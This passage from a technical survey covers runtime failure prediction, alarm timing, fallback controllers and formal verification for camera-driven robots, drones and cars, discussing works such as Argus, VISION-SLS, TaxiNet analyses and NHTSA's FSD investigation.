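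Rajaprakash and colleagues also report areas under the ROC curve, which rose from 0.26 to 0.38 for π₀ on the real arm. These areas cover only the part of the curve reached by the nine alarm settings, so they are not comparable with the AUROC scores elsewhere.

Combining changes to the scene with changes to the instruction worked better than either alone. With OpenVLA in simulation, the best F1 score rose from 0.922 with visual changes alone to 0.959 with both. A probe trained entirely in simulation and calibrated on disturbed runs from the real arm also worked better than one trained and calibrated on the smaller set of real runs.

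The Donkey Car team kept its test faults out of the data used for fitting. In the SAFECAST experiments, by contrast, clutter and new objects appear in both the added data and the real test, so the results mostly show that it helps to prepare for expected kinds of disturbance. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that performance may still fall under other kinds of disturbance, and that the added data does not restore the conformal guarantee.

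### Novelty and danger

As the third section noted, a robot can succeed in an unfamiliar scene and fail in a familiar one. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues made a related argument about neural networks in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2023): engineers should judge a monitor by whether it rejects the network's wrong outputs, not by whether it recognises unusual inputs. Their experiments showed that a monitor can recognise unusual inputs well and still give a false impression of safety.

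In the Donkey Car data, blur and darkness made the images unusual, but the car was safe in 70.7% of blurred frames and 63.4% of dark ones, compared with 52.5% of frames from ordinary drives. A high perception score was therefore a reason to doubt the prediction, but it did not indicate that the car was about to leave the track. Moving the prediction toward 0.5 is consistent with that doubt, whereas moving it toward 0 would have treated every unusual image as dangerous.

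Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, look for uncertainty about the action instead of novelty in the image. Their method applies to controllers that turn random noise into an action in small steps. At each step, the network outputs a velocity, the direction and amount by which to change the unfinished action. The team fine-tunes two copies of the controller on the same data in different orders, then compares their velocities v₁ and v₂ at the same intermediate points. The disagreement score is the average over the steps of

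s/(1 − s) × ‖v₁ − v₂‖²

where s runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished action. The weight s/(1 − s) is 0.11 at s = 0.1, 1 at s = 0.5 and 9 at s = 0.9, so disagreement about the nearly finished action counts most. With exact velocities and infinitely small steps, the weighted sum would equal the KL divergence between the two controllers' distributions of actions. Two copies that have seen enough similar examples should agree, even if the image contains a new object that does not matter to the task.

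The team measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs without an alarm. The disagreement score reached 79% on LIBERO-Plus and averaged 72% across all three test settings, including a real arm with unfamiliar objects in the background. The best alternative, a detector of unusual observations called logpZO, averaged 64%.

The disagreement score's advantage is that it raises fewer false alarms. It raised none in 81% of successful runs, compared with 58% for logpZO. If these figures cover the same runs as the averages, the disagreement score detected about 63% of failures and logpZO about 70%. A designer who cares mainly about missed hazards might therefore prefer logpZO, or lower the disagreement score's alarm threshold.

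In the real-arm tests, comparing two copies of the controller added 89 milliseconds to each action. Four copies raised balanced accuracy from 73% to 78% but added 251 milliseconds. Like the world models in the fourth section's ensembles, the copies can also make the same mistake, because they start from the same pretrained network and learn from the same data.

*EqC* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) builds the warning signal into the controller itself. The controller learns an energy function, which assigns a number to each combination of scene and action. To choose an action, the controller starts from a random one and repeatedly changes it to increase the energy. Training on demonstrations also fixes how much of the increase should remain at each stage. Halfway to the final action, for example, the remaining increase should be 1.6 times the squared distance between the starting and final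 actions. If it is 2.1 times instead, the deviation is 0.5. The warning score is the average size of these deviations, and an alarm sounds when the score stays above a threshold for several plans in a row.

Zhang and colleagues tested this score on pooled runs from the original LIBERO tasks and the seven kinds of disturbance in LIBERO-Plus. They counted a disturbed run as negative if the robot succeeded, so a detector got no credit for flagging harmless changes. The score had an AUROC of 0.924. An existing detector, Diff-DAgger, had an AUROC of 0.889 on the same controller and 0.843 on π₀.

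Pooling the conditions makes failures easier to detect, because some disturbances cause far more failures than others. The controller succeeded in 94.3% of undisturbed runs but in only 39.0% of runs with a changed starting position. If all eight conditions were equally common, a detector that only recognised the condition would have an AUROC of about 0.73. The energy score's AUROC is well above this, so the score must also separate successes from failures within at least some conditions. It works only with controllers trained in this way, so an engineer would have to retrain an existing controller to use it.

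## From prediction to alarm and fallback at run time

A runtime monitor compares the predictor's score with a threshold, raises an alarm, switches control to a fallback, and returns control to the learned controller once the danger has passed. Even with an accurate predictor, a car can crash if the fallback takes over too late to keep it safe.

### How early the alarm must come

As noted in the sixth section, the alarm for Farid and colleagues' drone must come at least ten frames, or half a second, before a crash to leave time to stop. That half second covers only the stopping, and every step between the camera and the motors increases the lead time needed.

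Suppose the camera takes 50 milliseconds to deliver an image, and the predictor takes another 50 to compute a safety chance of 0.40. This is below the alarm threshold of 0.60, but the monitor waits for five low scores in a row, which takes four more frames, or 200 milliseconds. The drone then needs 500 milliseconds to stop. The required lead time is

0.05 + 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.50 = 0.80 seconds

or 16 frames. The ten-step horizon of the drone's predictor would not be enough in this example.

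Counting the full stopping time leaves a margin, because a drone that slows at a constant rate covers only half the distance it would have flown in that time at full speed. In theory, it could start braking 0.25 seconds before it would have hit a fixed obstacle and still stop just in front of it.

The lead time also depends on speed. The braking car in the fourth section takes 2 seconds and 10 metres to stop from 10 m/s, but from 20 m/s it would take 4 seconds and 40 metres. A horizon long enough for slow driving may be too short for fast driving, and predictions become less accurate as the horizon grows. Shortening the delays lets the designer use a shorter, more accurate forecast.

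### How false alarms add up

Suppose a monitor processes 20 frames per second, or 1,200 per minute, and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of them. If false alarms were independent from frame to frame, the probability of at least one in a minute would be 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%. Reducing this to 1% would require a false-alarm rate of about one frame in 120,000.

In practice, false alarms come in bursts because a patch of glare lasts for many frames. If each false alarm has a 90% chance of continuing into the next frame, the average burst lasts ten frames. With the same 0.1% of frames affected, there are 0.12 bursts per minute, and the chance of a false alarm in a given minute is about 11%.

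When failures are rare, most alarms can be false, as discussed in the third section. Suppose 1% of runs fail, and the monitor detects 90% of failures but also raises an alarm in 5% of successful runs. In 1,000 runs, the monitor raises an alarm, on average, in 9 of the 10 that fail and 49.5 of the 990 that succeed. Only 9 of 58.5 alarms, or 15%, come before a failure. Detecting every failure would raise this share only to 17%, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.5% would raise it to 65%.

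Such a monitor can still be worthwhile. If a crash is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary stop, as in the fifth section's example, ten crashes without a monitor are as bad as 500 stops. With the monitor, there are 58.5 stops and one crash, which together are as bad as 108.5 stops. But this assumes that stopping always prevents the crash. If it works only half the time, 4.5 of the 9 detected failures still end in a crash, and the total rises to the equivalent of 333.5 stops.

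### Persistence rules and per-run thresholds

A persistence rule ignores brief alarms. If false alarms were independent, requiring two in a row would reduce the chance of a false alarm per minute from 70% to about 0.1% and delay the alarm by one frame. In the example with bursts, requiring five in a row delays the alarm by 0.2 seconds and reduces the chance only from 11% to 8%, because about two thirds of bursts last at least five frames.

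Requiring an unbroken series can also delay or prevent detecting real hazards. If a predictor has an independent 90% chance of recognising a hazard in each frame, it has a 59% chance of recognising it in all of the first five frames and a 92% chance of recognising it in at least four of them, so a four-out-of-five rule detects the hazard more reliably.

In *ARGUS*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested several rules of this kind on a monitor for end-to-end driving networks. Argus reconstructs the positions and speeds of nearby road users from the car's cameras, then predicts everyone's movements over the next three seconds. It warns if the car's planned path leads to a collision and the predicted time to impact has not increased since the previous frame. It also checks for missed stop signs and red lights, and for cars that have stopped without a valid reason. The table shows the results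 for the driving network UniAD on ten simulated routes. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced by a penalty for each violation.

| Warnings needed for a takeover | Takeovers that were necessary | Violations preceded by a takeover | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 30% | 100% | 78.5 |
| 2 of 3 | 40% | 100% | 72.4 |
| 3 of 5 | 50% | 100% | 80.6 |
| 4 of 5 | 67% | 100% | 83.6 |
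| 5 of 5 | 57% | 67% | 68.7 |
| 8 of 10 | 60% | 50% | 64.6 |

The team chose a threshold of four warnings out of five. Requiring all five made the monitor miss a third of the violations. The reported percentages could come from as few as six violations, so the best threshold may differ on other routes. The article says the number of warnings must exceed the threshold, but a five-out-of-five rule would then never trigger, so reaching the threshold must be enough.

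A designer can also set the threshold so that, for example, only 5% of successful runs contain any alarm. Several of the robot-arm detectors in the third section do this, which controls the false-alarm rate that an operator notices. But the threshold must then allow for the lowest score in each successful run, which delays alarms. Suppose the predicted chance of safety falls steadily from 1 to 0 over the two seconds before a crash. A threshold of 0.6 triggers the alarm 1.2 seconds before the crash. If brief dips in successful runs force the designer to lower the threshold to 0.3, the alarm comes 0.6 seconds before. If the detector also waits for five low scores in a row, the alarm comes 0.4 seconds before, which is less than the drone's stopping time.

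Longer runs have more such dips. A threshold calibrated on one-minute flights will therefore cause false alarms in more than 5% of ten-minute flights.

### Simplex and the moment of takeover

The Simplex architecture is a standard design for switching between controllers. *Causal Scene Narration* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts. An advanced, unverified controller normally drives. A simpler and more conservative controller runs alongside it as the fallback. A decision module checks at every step whether the system is still within a safe region, and switches to the fallback if it is not.

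This design works only if the fallback takes over in a state from which it can keep the car safe. Let R be the set of such states. The decision module must switch early enough that the car will still be in R when the fallback gains control. Suppose a car travelling at 10 m/s needs 10 metres to stop. If switching takes 0.3 seconds, the car travels 3 metres before it starts braking, so the decision module must act while the obstacle is at least 13 metres away. At 12 metres, immediate braking would still save the car, but the car would leave R before the fallback gained control.

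R depends on the fallback. A latent safety filter estimates a similar set for its own safety policy, which may steer around an obstacle when braking alone would fail. That estimate doesn't apply to a different fallback, such as an emergency stop. Stopping can also be dangerous. Argus treats a car that has stopped in traffic without a valid reason as a hazard and takes over to get it moving.

The monitor also needs a rule for returning control, or it may switch back and forth every few frames. Argus returns control after 20 consecutive frames without a warning, which is one second of simulated time. On the ten routes, this gave a higher driving score (83.6) than waiting for 10 frames (75.2) or 40 (79.7). Li and colleagues keep their fallback in control for at least 20 steps, also about one second, and until the car is back within the safe region. The end-to-end controller may still drive poorly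 after the handover if the fallback has left the car in a position that was rare in the training data.

### A fallback that keeps driving

Argus's fallback plans a route around obstacles and sets the speed with the intelligent driver model, a formula for following the car in front at a safe distance. It applies this formula to the nearest car ahead, to any road user that the monitor predicts will hit the controlled car, and to stop signs and red lights. It uses the lowest of the resulting speeds.

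Wang and colleagues added Argus to three driving networks and tested them on 220 routes in the simulator CARLA, with these results:

| Network | Collisions per km | Stalls per km | Route completed | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 8.23 → 4.31 | 3.51 → 0.64 | 51.5% → 72.1% | 39.3 → 60.2 |
| UniAD | 10.66 → 4.90 | 2.30 → 0.61 | 68.7% → 84.0% | 44.6 → 68.6 |
| VAD | 10.67 → 5.16 | 3.11 → 0.92 | 61.6% → 83.7% | 43.3 → 67.0 |

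Argus roughly halved the collision rate, and the cars also completed more of their routes. Task performance did not fall on these measures, mainly because the fallback keeps driving instead of stopping.

The driving score rose by an average of 54% on these routes. The abstract's figure of 150% also includes an average gain of 247% on 20 longer routes. On the longer routes, UniAD's score rose from 0.50 to 2.11 out of 100, and no network completed any of them, with or without Argus.

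The choice of fallback made a large difference to the collision rate. On the ten-route test with UniAD, the full fallback had no collisions, while a version that followed only the nearest car ahead and did not plan detours had 12.32 per kilometre.

Wang and colleagues count a takeover as necessary if a violation follows within three seconds. Across all 240 routes, about 64% of takeovers were necessary, and a takeover preceded 94% of violations. But a successful takeover prevents the violation that would have made it count as necessary, so these figures make sense only if the team compared the alarms with violations in runs where Argus did not intervene, which the article does not explain.

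Wang and colleagues also argue that Argus guarantees safety, assuming accurate perception, a monitor that detects every hazard of the three kinds, and a fallback that keeps the car safe once it has control. They say that control switches in much less than one frame, but they ignore the time needed to collect four warnings. During that time, the car may get too close to an obstacle to stop. When they replaced Argus's camera-based reconstruction with the simulator's true positions, the cars still had about four collisions per kilometre. Perception errors therefore explain only a small part of the remaining collisions.

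The delay could be much longer on a real car. UniAD took about 535 milliseconds to plan each path on the team's hardware, and the monitor took about 365 milliseconds to check it. If the monitor checks each path as it arrives, the fourth warning comes about two seconds after the first of the four paths arrives, which leaves about one second of the three-second forecast. If the simulator's clock paused during these calculations, the driving scores would not include this delay. The fallback's settings also assume braking at 20 m/s², about twice the acceleration due to gravity and more than ordinary car tyres can deliver.

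Argus's monitor uses the same cameras as the driving network, so a dirty lens could affect both. Some systems try to correct perception errors at run time instead of switching controllers.

### Monitors that made driving worse

Li and colleagues tested two monitors on LMDrive, a VLA that drives a simulated car, to see whether runtime monitoring would improve safety further when added to their main method, causal scene narration. This method rewrites the instructions that the network receives. For example, it combines "turn left" and a separate warning about pedestrians into one instruction to turn left but yield to a pedestrian 12 metres away.

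The first monitor brakes hard when the time to collision (the distance to an obstacle divided by the closing speed) drops below two seconds. The second monitor uses the Simplex design and switches to the fallback if the planned path does not turn in the instructed direction, or if the car is stuck while the network applies the throttle. It checks the direction only before a junction, because the planned path looks straighter once the car has started to turn, which would cause false alarms.

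The table shows averages over five repetitions of 16 routes. Every run used a version of LMDrive that the team had trained further on ranked driving actions. An infraction score of 1 means no violations.

| Configuration | Driving score | Route completed | Infraction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 32.5 | 44.9% | 0.754 |
| Emergency braking | 22.0 | 33.7% | 0.658 |
| Direction monitor | 33.2 | 44.5% | 0.787 |
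| Narration, no monitor | 40.5 | 51.9% | 0.789 |
| Narration and direction monitor | 35.7 | 48.6% | 0.754 |

Emergency braking reduced task performance and safety. False alarms made the car stop and restart repeatedly until the simulator ended the route because the car was blocked. A two-second threshold is common in collision warning systems, but designers evidently need to check how often it triggers in normal driving before using it for automatic braking.

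In 96 logged runs, the direction monitor never triggered a switch. It therefore caused no false takeovers, but the cars still committed violations that it wasn't designed to detect. Adding the monitor made little difference without narration, but with narration the driving score fell by 4.7 points.

Li and colleagues attribute this drop to limits that the monitor's software places on steering and throttle even when there is no alarm. With narration, the network receives information about hazards earlier and steers more sharply to avoid them, and the limits cut these manoeuvres short. The logs show that the switch did not cause the drop. The drop itself is less certain, because the 95% confidence intervals for the two driving scores overlap slightly. A designer can avoid such interference by leaving the controller's commands unchanged until an alarm, or by testing any permanent limits as part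 of the controller.

Even if the direction monitor had triggered, the fallback would have driven using the simulator's map and the true positions of other road users. A real car would have to get this information from its own sensors.

### Correcting a robot arm before it loses sight of its goal

A fallback can also make small corrections instead of replacing the controller. In *To Do or Not to Do*, Ahmed, Akash and Begum (2026) developed a recovery controller for robot arms that learn tasks from camera recordings of demonstrations. It is designed to keep the arm in positions where the goal is visible and the view resembles the demonstrations.

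To find these positions, the team builds a three-dimensional model of the scene from the demonstration images and renders the camera's view from many nearby positions. It passes each view through the controller's image encoder and measures the Mahalanobis distance between the view's features and those from the demonstrations. A second score measures how close the goal is to the centre of the image. Multiplying the two gives a score h for each position. At run time, the recovery controller changes the original controller's proposed movement as little as possible while keeping the arm within the region of acceptable scores. It starts correcting before the arm reaches the edge of that region.

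The formulas need two corrections before anyone can reuse them. The article defines the acceptable region as all positions where h is zero or more, but h is a product of two scores between 0 and 1 and is never negative, so the designer has to choose a positive threshold. The constraint on the corrected movement also has the wrong sign, so at the edge of the region it would prevent the arm from moving back inside.

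The team tested two controllers, Diffusion Policy and a variant called Crossway Diffusion. A simulated arm had to lift an object, and a real arm had to sort sweets. The table gives success rates without and with recovery. In the disturbed runs, the team started the arm from new positions, pushed it off course and put unfamiliar objects in the scene.

| Controller and setting | Familiar conditions | Disturbed runs |
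|---|---|---|
| Crossway Diffusion, simulation | 92% → 100% | 48% → 90% |
| Diffusion Policy, simulation | 78% → 99% | 35% → 89% |
| Crossway Diffusion, real arm | 62% → 86% | 42% → 84% |
| Diffusion Policy, real arm | 68% → 85% | 45% → 83% |

Recovery raised the success rate in every setting, especially in disturbed runs. The baselines are not entirely consistent, because another table in the article lists success rates of only 40% to 70% for Diffusion Policy in simulation under familiar conditions.

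These results show a gain in task performance, but the experiments didn't measure collisions, excessive force or other harm. Ahmed and colleagues define safety as an "execution guarantee", meaning that the controller achieves its best possible success rate from within the region. Even at this rate, about one run in seven on the real arm failed. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that the recovery controller can be too cautious in confined spaces, but they don't report how often it intervened or how much time it added. The method also requires a new region for each goal, and it assumes that nothing blocks the view of the goal unless it also did so in the demonstrations.

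### When the fallback is a human driver

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, perceives the road using only cameras and relies on the driver as its fallback. A separate degradation detection system is meant to recognise when glare, fog or dust makes the images unreliable, and to warn the driver. On 17 October 2024, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating crashes in such conditions after four were reported.

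NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) closed the first stage of the investigation in March 2026 and covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or did not alert the driver, until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes of this kind, and in each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

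These are NHTSA's observations about individual crashes. The broader claim, that FSD fails to detect poor visibility and warn drivers appropriately, is still an allegation. The document describes it as a concern, and NHTSA's later letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), calls it an "alleged defect". Tesla's analysis found that an updated degradation detection system might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla had started work on the update the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. NHTSA believes that limitations in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting of such crashes.

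The investigation then moved to a second stage, called an engineering analysis. NHTSA (2026) estimates that this stage covers 3.2 million vehicles, compared with 2.4 million in the first.

Much of the July 2026 letter concerns lead time. NHTSA asks how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction after it comes into view, how long until the driver gets an alert, and how long after that FSD disengages. These intervals matter because a driver needs more time than an automatic brake. Suppose a driver takes 1.5 seconds to respond at 25 m/s and then brakes at 5 m/s². The car travels 37.5 metres before it starts to slow and another 62.5 before it stops. The alert therefore has to come at least 100 metres, or four seconds at 25 m/s, before a stationary obstacle. In thick fog, neither the cameras nor the driver may be able to see that far.

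In the letter, NHTSA also asks about the balance between missed hazards and false alarms, including the thresholds that trigger alerts, the numbers of correct and false detections, and any loss of detection caused by efforts to reduce unnecessary braking. According to the letter, a 2024 update changed one degradation alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA asks why Tesla made this change and whether it tested the effect on drivers' ability to recognise that they needed to intervene.

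A human fallback needs to be paying attention as well as have enough time. The letter says that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded FSD's abilities, or that they were responsible for intervening. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) describes a related problem, automation complacency, in which drivers become less vigilant because the system usually works well. Better everyday performance could therefore make drivers a less reliable fallback.

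Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to reply to the letter. In October, Digital Trends still described the engineering analysis as ongoing. NHTSA does not conclude in any of the three documents that the vehicles have a safety defect.

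## Proving closed-loop safety with a model of perception error

An engineer could try to prove before deployment that the controller always keeps the system in the safe region, instead of relying on alarms. Such a proof needs the dynamics f, the controller h and the camera o, in the notation of the first section. Engineers often know f well enough, and h is a network whose weights they can inspect, but nobody has a formula for all the images a scene can produce. The proof therefore replaces the camera with a model. The model can be a generative network that draws images, a table of error probabilities, or a bound on the error of the position estimated from an image. The proof holds for the real system only if the model is right.

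### A lane with a bounded error

Suppose the middle of a car must stay within 1.2 metres of the centre of its lane. A camera estimates the car's offset x with an error e of at most 0.3 metres. At each step, the controller moves the car back by a fifth of the estimated offset, and wind shifts it by w, which is at most 0.1 metres. The next offset is

x′ = x − 0.2(x + e) + w = 0.8x − 0.2e + w

If the car is 0.8 metres to the right, the camera may report only 0.5. The controller then moves the car back by 0.1 metres, and if the wind pushes it out by 0.1, it stays at 0.8. From any smaller offset, the next offset is at most 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.06 + 0.1 = 0.8 metres. A car that starts within 0.8 metres of the centre therefore stays within that distance, with at least 0.4 metres to spare. For an error bound of ε metres, this limit is ε + 0.5 metres, so the proof works for any ε up to 0.7.

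If fog raises the error to 0.9 metres, the camera may report that a car 0.8 metres to the right is 0.1 metres to the left. The controller then steers 0.02 metres further right, the wind adds 0.1, and the car is at 0.92. One such step does no harm, but if the error and the wind persist, the car crosses the edge in five steps. The calculation was correct for the error it assumed, but the error in fog is larger.

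### Replacing the camera with an image generator

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), Katz, Corso and colleagues studied a small aircraft taxiing down a runway at 5 m/s. They recorded 10,000 images in a flight simulator and trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) to generate the view for any position and heading. Two more inputs, called latent variables, account for other differences between images, such as how much of a centre-line dash is visible. Connecting the generator to the controller gives a single network that turns four numbers into a steering command, so the proof doesn't have to consider every possible combination of pixels.

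The team divided the positions and headings into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verification tool found the smallest and largest steering angles that the combined network could output. The team then used the equations of motion to find every cell the aircraft could reach next. Repeating this showed that the aircraft stays on the runway from any position if its heading error is small enough. If it starts within 10 degrees of the runway's direction, it gets close to the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there. The analysis was inconclusive for an aircraft that starts near the edge and points outward, probably because it has no room to turn.

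This guarantee covers only images that the generator can produce. To check how well the generator covers the training images, Katz and colleagues found the closest image it could produce to each one. Because the training images did not include fog or darkness, this test provides little evidence about those conditions. The proof also required heavy simplification. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) reports that Katz's team shrank colour images of 200 × 360 pixels to 8 × 16 greyscale pixels and replaced the original generator with a smaller network that imitates it.

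Cai and colleagues also studied a car that has to brake for a stationary obstacle. They divided its starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells, and their method left 38% of them undecided. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) decides every cell for the greyscale version of the problem, proving 6,536 safe and finding at least one crash in each of the other 3,464. Most of these crashes are unavoidable, because even full braking, which slows the car by 7.9 m/s², cannot stop it in time from nearly a third of the starting states.

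The complete result uses Cai and colleagues' GAN, whose images match simulator frames poorly, with a structural similarity score of 0.449, where 1 means identical. Akinwande and colleagues instead propose a world model with latent variables that represent physical conditions such as lighting, so that it is clear which conditions a proof covers. Its images score 0.713 in greyscale and 0.823 in colour. With the colour version, they have so far decided 82% of the cells. They acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects the world model to a real camera.

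Networks that are easier to verify may also be less accurate. Akinwande and colleagues used about 10 GPU-hours per network and verified 120 cells for a small convolutional network that estimates the distance to the obstacle. They verified only 10 cells for a larger attention network, whose average error was less than half that of the small network.

Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, train the controller itself to be easier to prove safe. They assume known dynamics, and a generator that can draw an image within a distance ε of every real one. Their guarantee covers the worst case over images but is statistical over starting states. They sample 2,000 starting states and check each one against all the images that the generator could draw over the next K steps. With 95% confidence, the share of all starting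 states that are safe is at least the verified share minus

√(ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 2,000)) = 0.030

The bound is 92% if 1,900 of the 2,000 states pass and 97% if all of them pass. An exact binomial calculation would give 99.85% when all of them pass.

Ma, Wu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated aircraft, a simulated car, a small physical car in a model town and a simulated drone. The images were greyscale, with 8 × 16 pixels for the aircraft and cars and 64 × 64 for the drone. The method gave higher safety bounds than three existing training methods. However, the safety rules they list for the drone limit its altitude and tilt, but not its distance from the obstacle it has to avoid. Their assumption about the generator concerns its error on the worst image, but they tested it by the average error, which can be low even if the generator cannot approximate a few images, perhaps those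 with glare.

### Replacing the camera with a table of probabilities

A table of error probabilities works with images and networks of any size, because it treats the camera and the network as one black box. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues built such a table for TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that estimates an aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line of a taxiway (*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, 2023). They divided headings into three classes and counted how often TaxiNet confused one class with another on 11,108 images.

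| True heading class | Estimated as 0 | Estimated as 1 | Estimated as 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| 1 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| 2 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

The team combined this table and a similar one for distance with simple models of the aircraft and its controller to form a Markov chain, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state. A program called a model checker then calculates the probability that the aircraft ever strays more than 8 metres from the centre line or turns by more than 35 degrees.

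The chain draws each step's error independently. TaxiNet misreads class 2 about 48% of the time, so if an aircraft stays in this class, the probability of five misreadings in a row in the chain is 0.484⁵, or 2.7%. But errors caused by glare tend to come in bursts, like the false alarms in the previous section, so the true probability could be much closer to 48%.

The 0% in the table is also uncertain, because finding no such error in 2,101 images is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.14% at 95% confidence. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore calculate confidence intervals for the final probabilities. In a second version of the system, a run-time check rejects images on which TaxiNet is less likely to be accurate. About 82% of the images pass. The system takes another image after each rejection, and stops or enters a safe mode after too many in a row.

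The analysis assumes that the images in use come from the same distribution as the 11,108 test images, so a single table can mislead when conditions change. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) reports that TaxiNet's accuracy on headings was 91.25% in bright images and 53.87% in dark ones. The paper uses a separate table for each condition and bounds the probability of failure even when the order of the conditions isn't known in advance.

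Suppose, for example, that the probability of failure is at most 1% in any bright stretch and 5% in any dark one, whatever the aircraft's state at the start of the stretch. The probability of failure over three bright stretches and one dark one, in any order, is then at most 1 − 0.99³ × 0.95, or 7.8%. The designer still has to list the conditions and collect a dataset for each.

### Perception contracts

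The error bound in the lane example is a simple perception contract. A contract M gives, for each true state x, the set M(x) of estimates that the perception system is allowed to output. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) defines two conditions. Conformance means that the actual estimate is in M(x) for every state x in a safe region R and every environment the contract covers. Correctness means that any estimate in M(x) leads to an action that keeps the system in R.

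In the lane example, M(x) runs from x − 0.3 to x + 0.3, and R runs from −0.8 to 0.8. The calculation proved correctness but assumed conformance, so engineers have to test conformance on data. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) applies this approach to an aircraft landing on a runway and a drone flying through gates. The analysis can also identify conditions in which the system may be unsafe, such as a low sun.

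A contract starts from the true state, which a car does not know while driving. Miao and colleagues therefore use the contract's preimage, the set of all states that could have produced the current estimate, and their controller acts as if the car were in the riskiest of these states. In the lane example, if the camera estimate is 0.5 metres, the true offset is between 0.2 and 0.8 metres, so the controller steers as if it were 0.8 and moves the car back by 0.16 metres instead of 0.1. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) had already used learned inverse contracts for control.

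Miao and colleagues prove that this correction keeps the car in R if three assumptions hold. The controller must be safe with perfect perception, the preimage must contain the true state, and an action that is safe in a riskier state must also be safe in a less risky one. The third assumption holds for the distance to the car ahead, because braking hard enough for a gap of 10 metres is also enough for 20. It fails for a lane with two edges if risk means distance from the centre, as in the paper's lane example. Suppose fog widens the contract to ±0.9 metres and the camera reports −0.1. The car could be at −0.8 or 0.8, which are equally risky but need opposite steering.

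### Correcting perception in 54 driving scenarios

Miao and colleagues tested the correction on a simulated car that had to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the car ahead. Three road shapes, six weather settings and three controllers gave 54 scenarios. With the true positions from the simulator, the car was safe in all of them. With learned perception (the object detector YOLO and the lane detector LaneNet), it hit the car ahead or left its lane in all 45 scenarios with fog or rain, but was safe in the nine with clear weather.

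The correction kept the car safe in 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios (73%) and in all nine clear ones. Runs took only 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception, so the improvement did not come from frequent stops. In the logs of the other 12 scenarios, the true state was sometimes outside the estimated preimage, which means that conformance had failed and the theorem did not apply.

The team estimated the preimages with a Bayesian neural network, whose weights are random, so repeated queries give different answers that together form a set of possible states. The data were 5,000 pairs of true states and estimates from three hours of driving with a safe controller. On test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. At that rate, a run of 100 steps would contain about nine violations, so conformance probably failed in many of the recovered scenarios too. The 33 recoveries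 are therefore better read as experimental evidence that the correction works than as cases covered by the theorem.

The choice of controller also mattered. Nine of the 12 unrecovered scenarios used a steering method called pure pursuit, and none used the simplest of the three controllers.

### Designing the controller around the error bound

*VISION-SLS* (Leeman, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) designs a new controller to tolerate perception errors, rather than certifying an existing end-to-end one. Each image first passes through DINOv2, a pretrained vision network. A small learned network then compresses the resulting features into a few numbers that should be a linear function of the robot's state. Training favours numbers from which the state can be worked out over several steps, so that they keep the information that matters for control and not just what stands out in the image.

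The team then uses images with known states to measure the errors in these numbers and fits a smooth upper bound, b(x), which varies with the state. In one test, an overhead camera with a partly blocked view watches a car in a simulated car park. The bound is large in the blocked area and smaller elsewhere.

The last step uses system level synthesis, a method that directly optimises how a controlled system responds to disturbances. It chooses a path and a feedback rule together, and computes a tube around the path that contains the car for all errors within the bounds. The whole tube must avoid obstacles. In the lane example, the tube is the strip within 0.8 metres of the centre. Because b(x) varies with position, the optimiser can also choose a path with better visibility. The resulting controller steered the car around the blocked area, while one designed for perfect perception drove through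 it.

Leeman and colleagues report 100% safety for their method, compared with 93% for a 2023 method by Yang, Pappas and colleagues. They took the 93% from the earlier paper rather than rerunning that method, and the test used 64 LiDAR measurements per step instead of images. With camera images, the simulated car reached its goal safely in 98.5% of 750 runs and violated a constraint in 1.6%. The controller that assumed perfect perception violated a constraint in 6.5%. A simulated drone with an onboard camera had no violations with either controller. A real wheeled robot completed all three runs in an office without a collision.

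The theorem applies only if the error bound holds at every step, so the violations do not contradict it. The fitting method penalises errors in the calibration data that exceed the bound but does not rule them out. On 500 random test states, the bound held for 91.4% when calibrated on 50 examples and for 99% when calibrated on 500. If errors were independent, a bound that held at 99% of steps would hold throughout only 74% of 30-step drives. Most drives are safe anyway, because the tube allows for errors that all push the car in the worst direction.

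Leeman and colleagues note that the bound is most reliable near its calibration data. In a new place, the team can keep the vision network and refit only b(x), but this requires images taken there with known states.

### Which assumptions can be checked while driving

The proofs need known dynamics and a valid model of the camera. The learned predictors in earlier sections can do without both, but a guarantee on the hazards they miss needs recorded failures that represent future ones. The proofs need the true state for each training image, but no recorded failures. Leeman and colleagues used about 300,000 images with known states for the simulated car.

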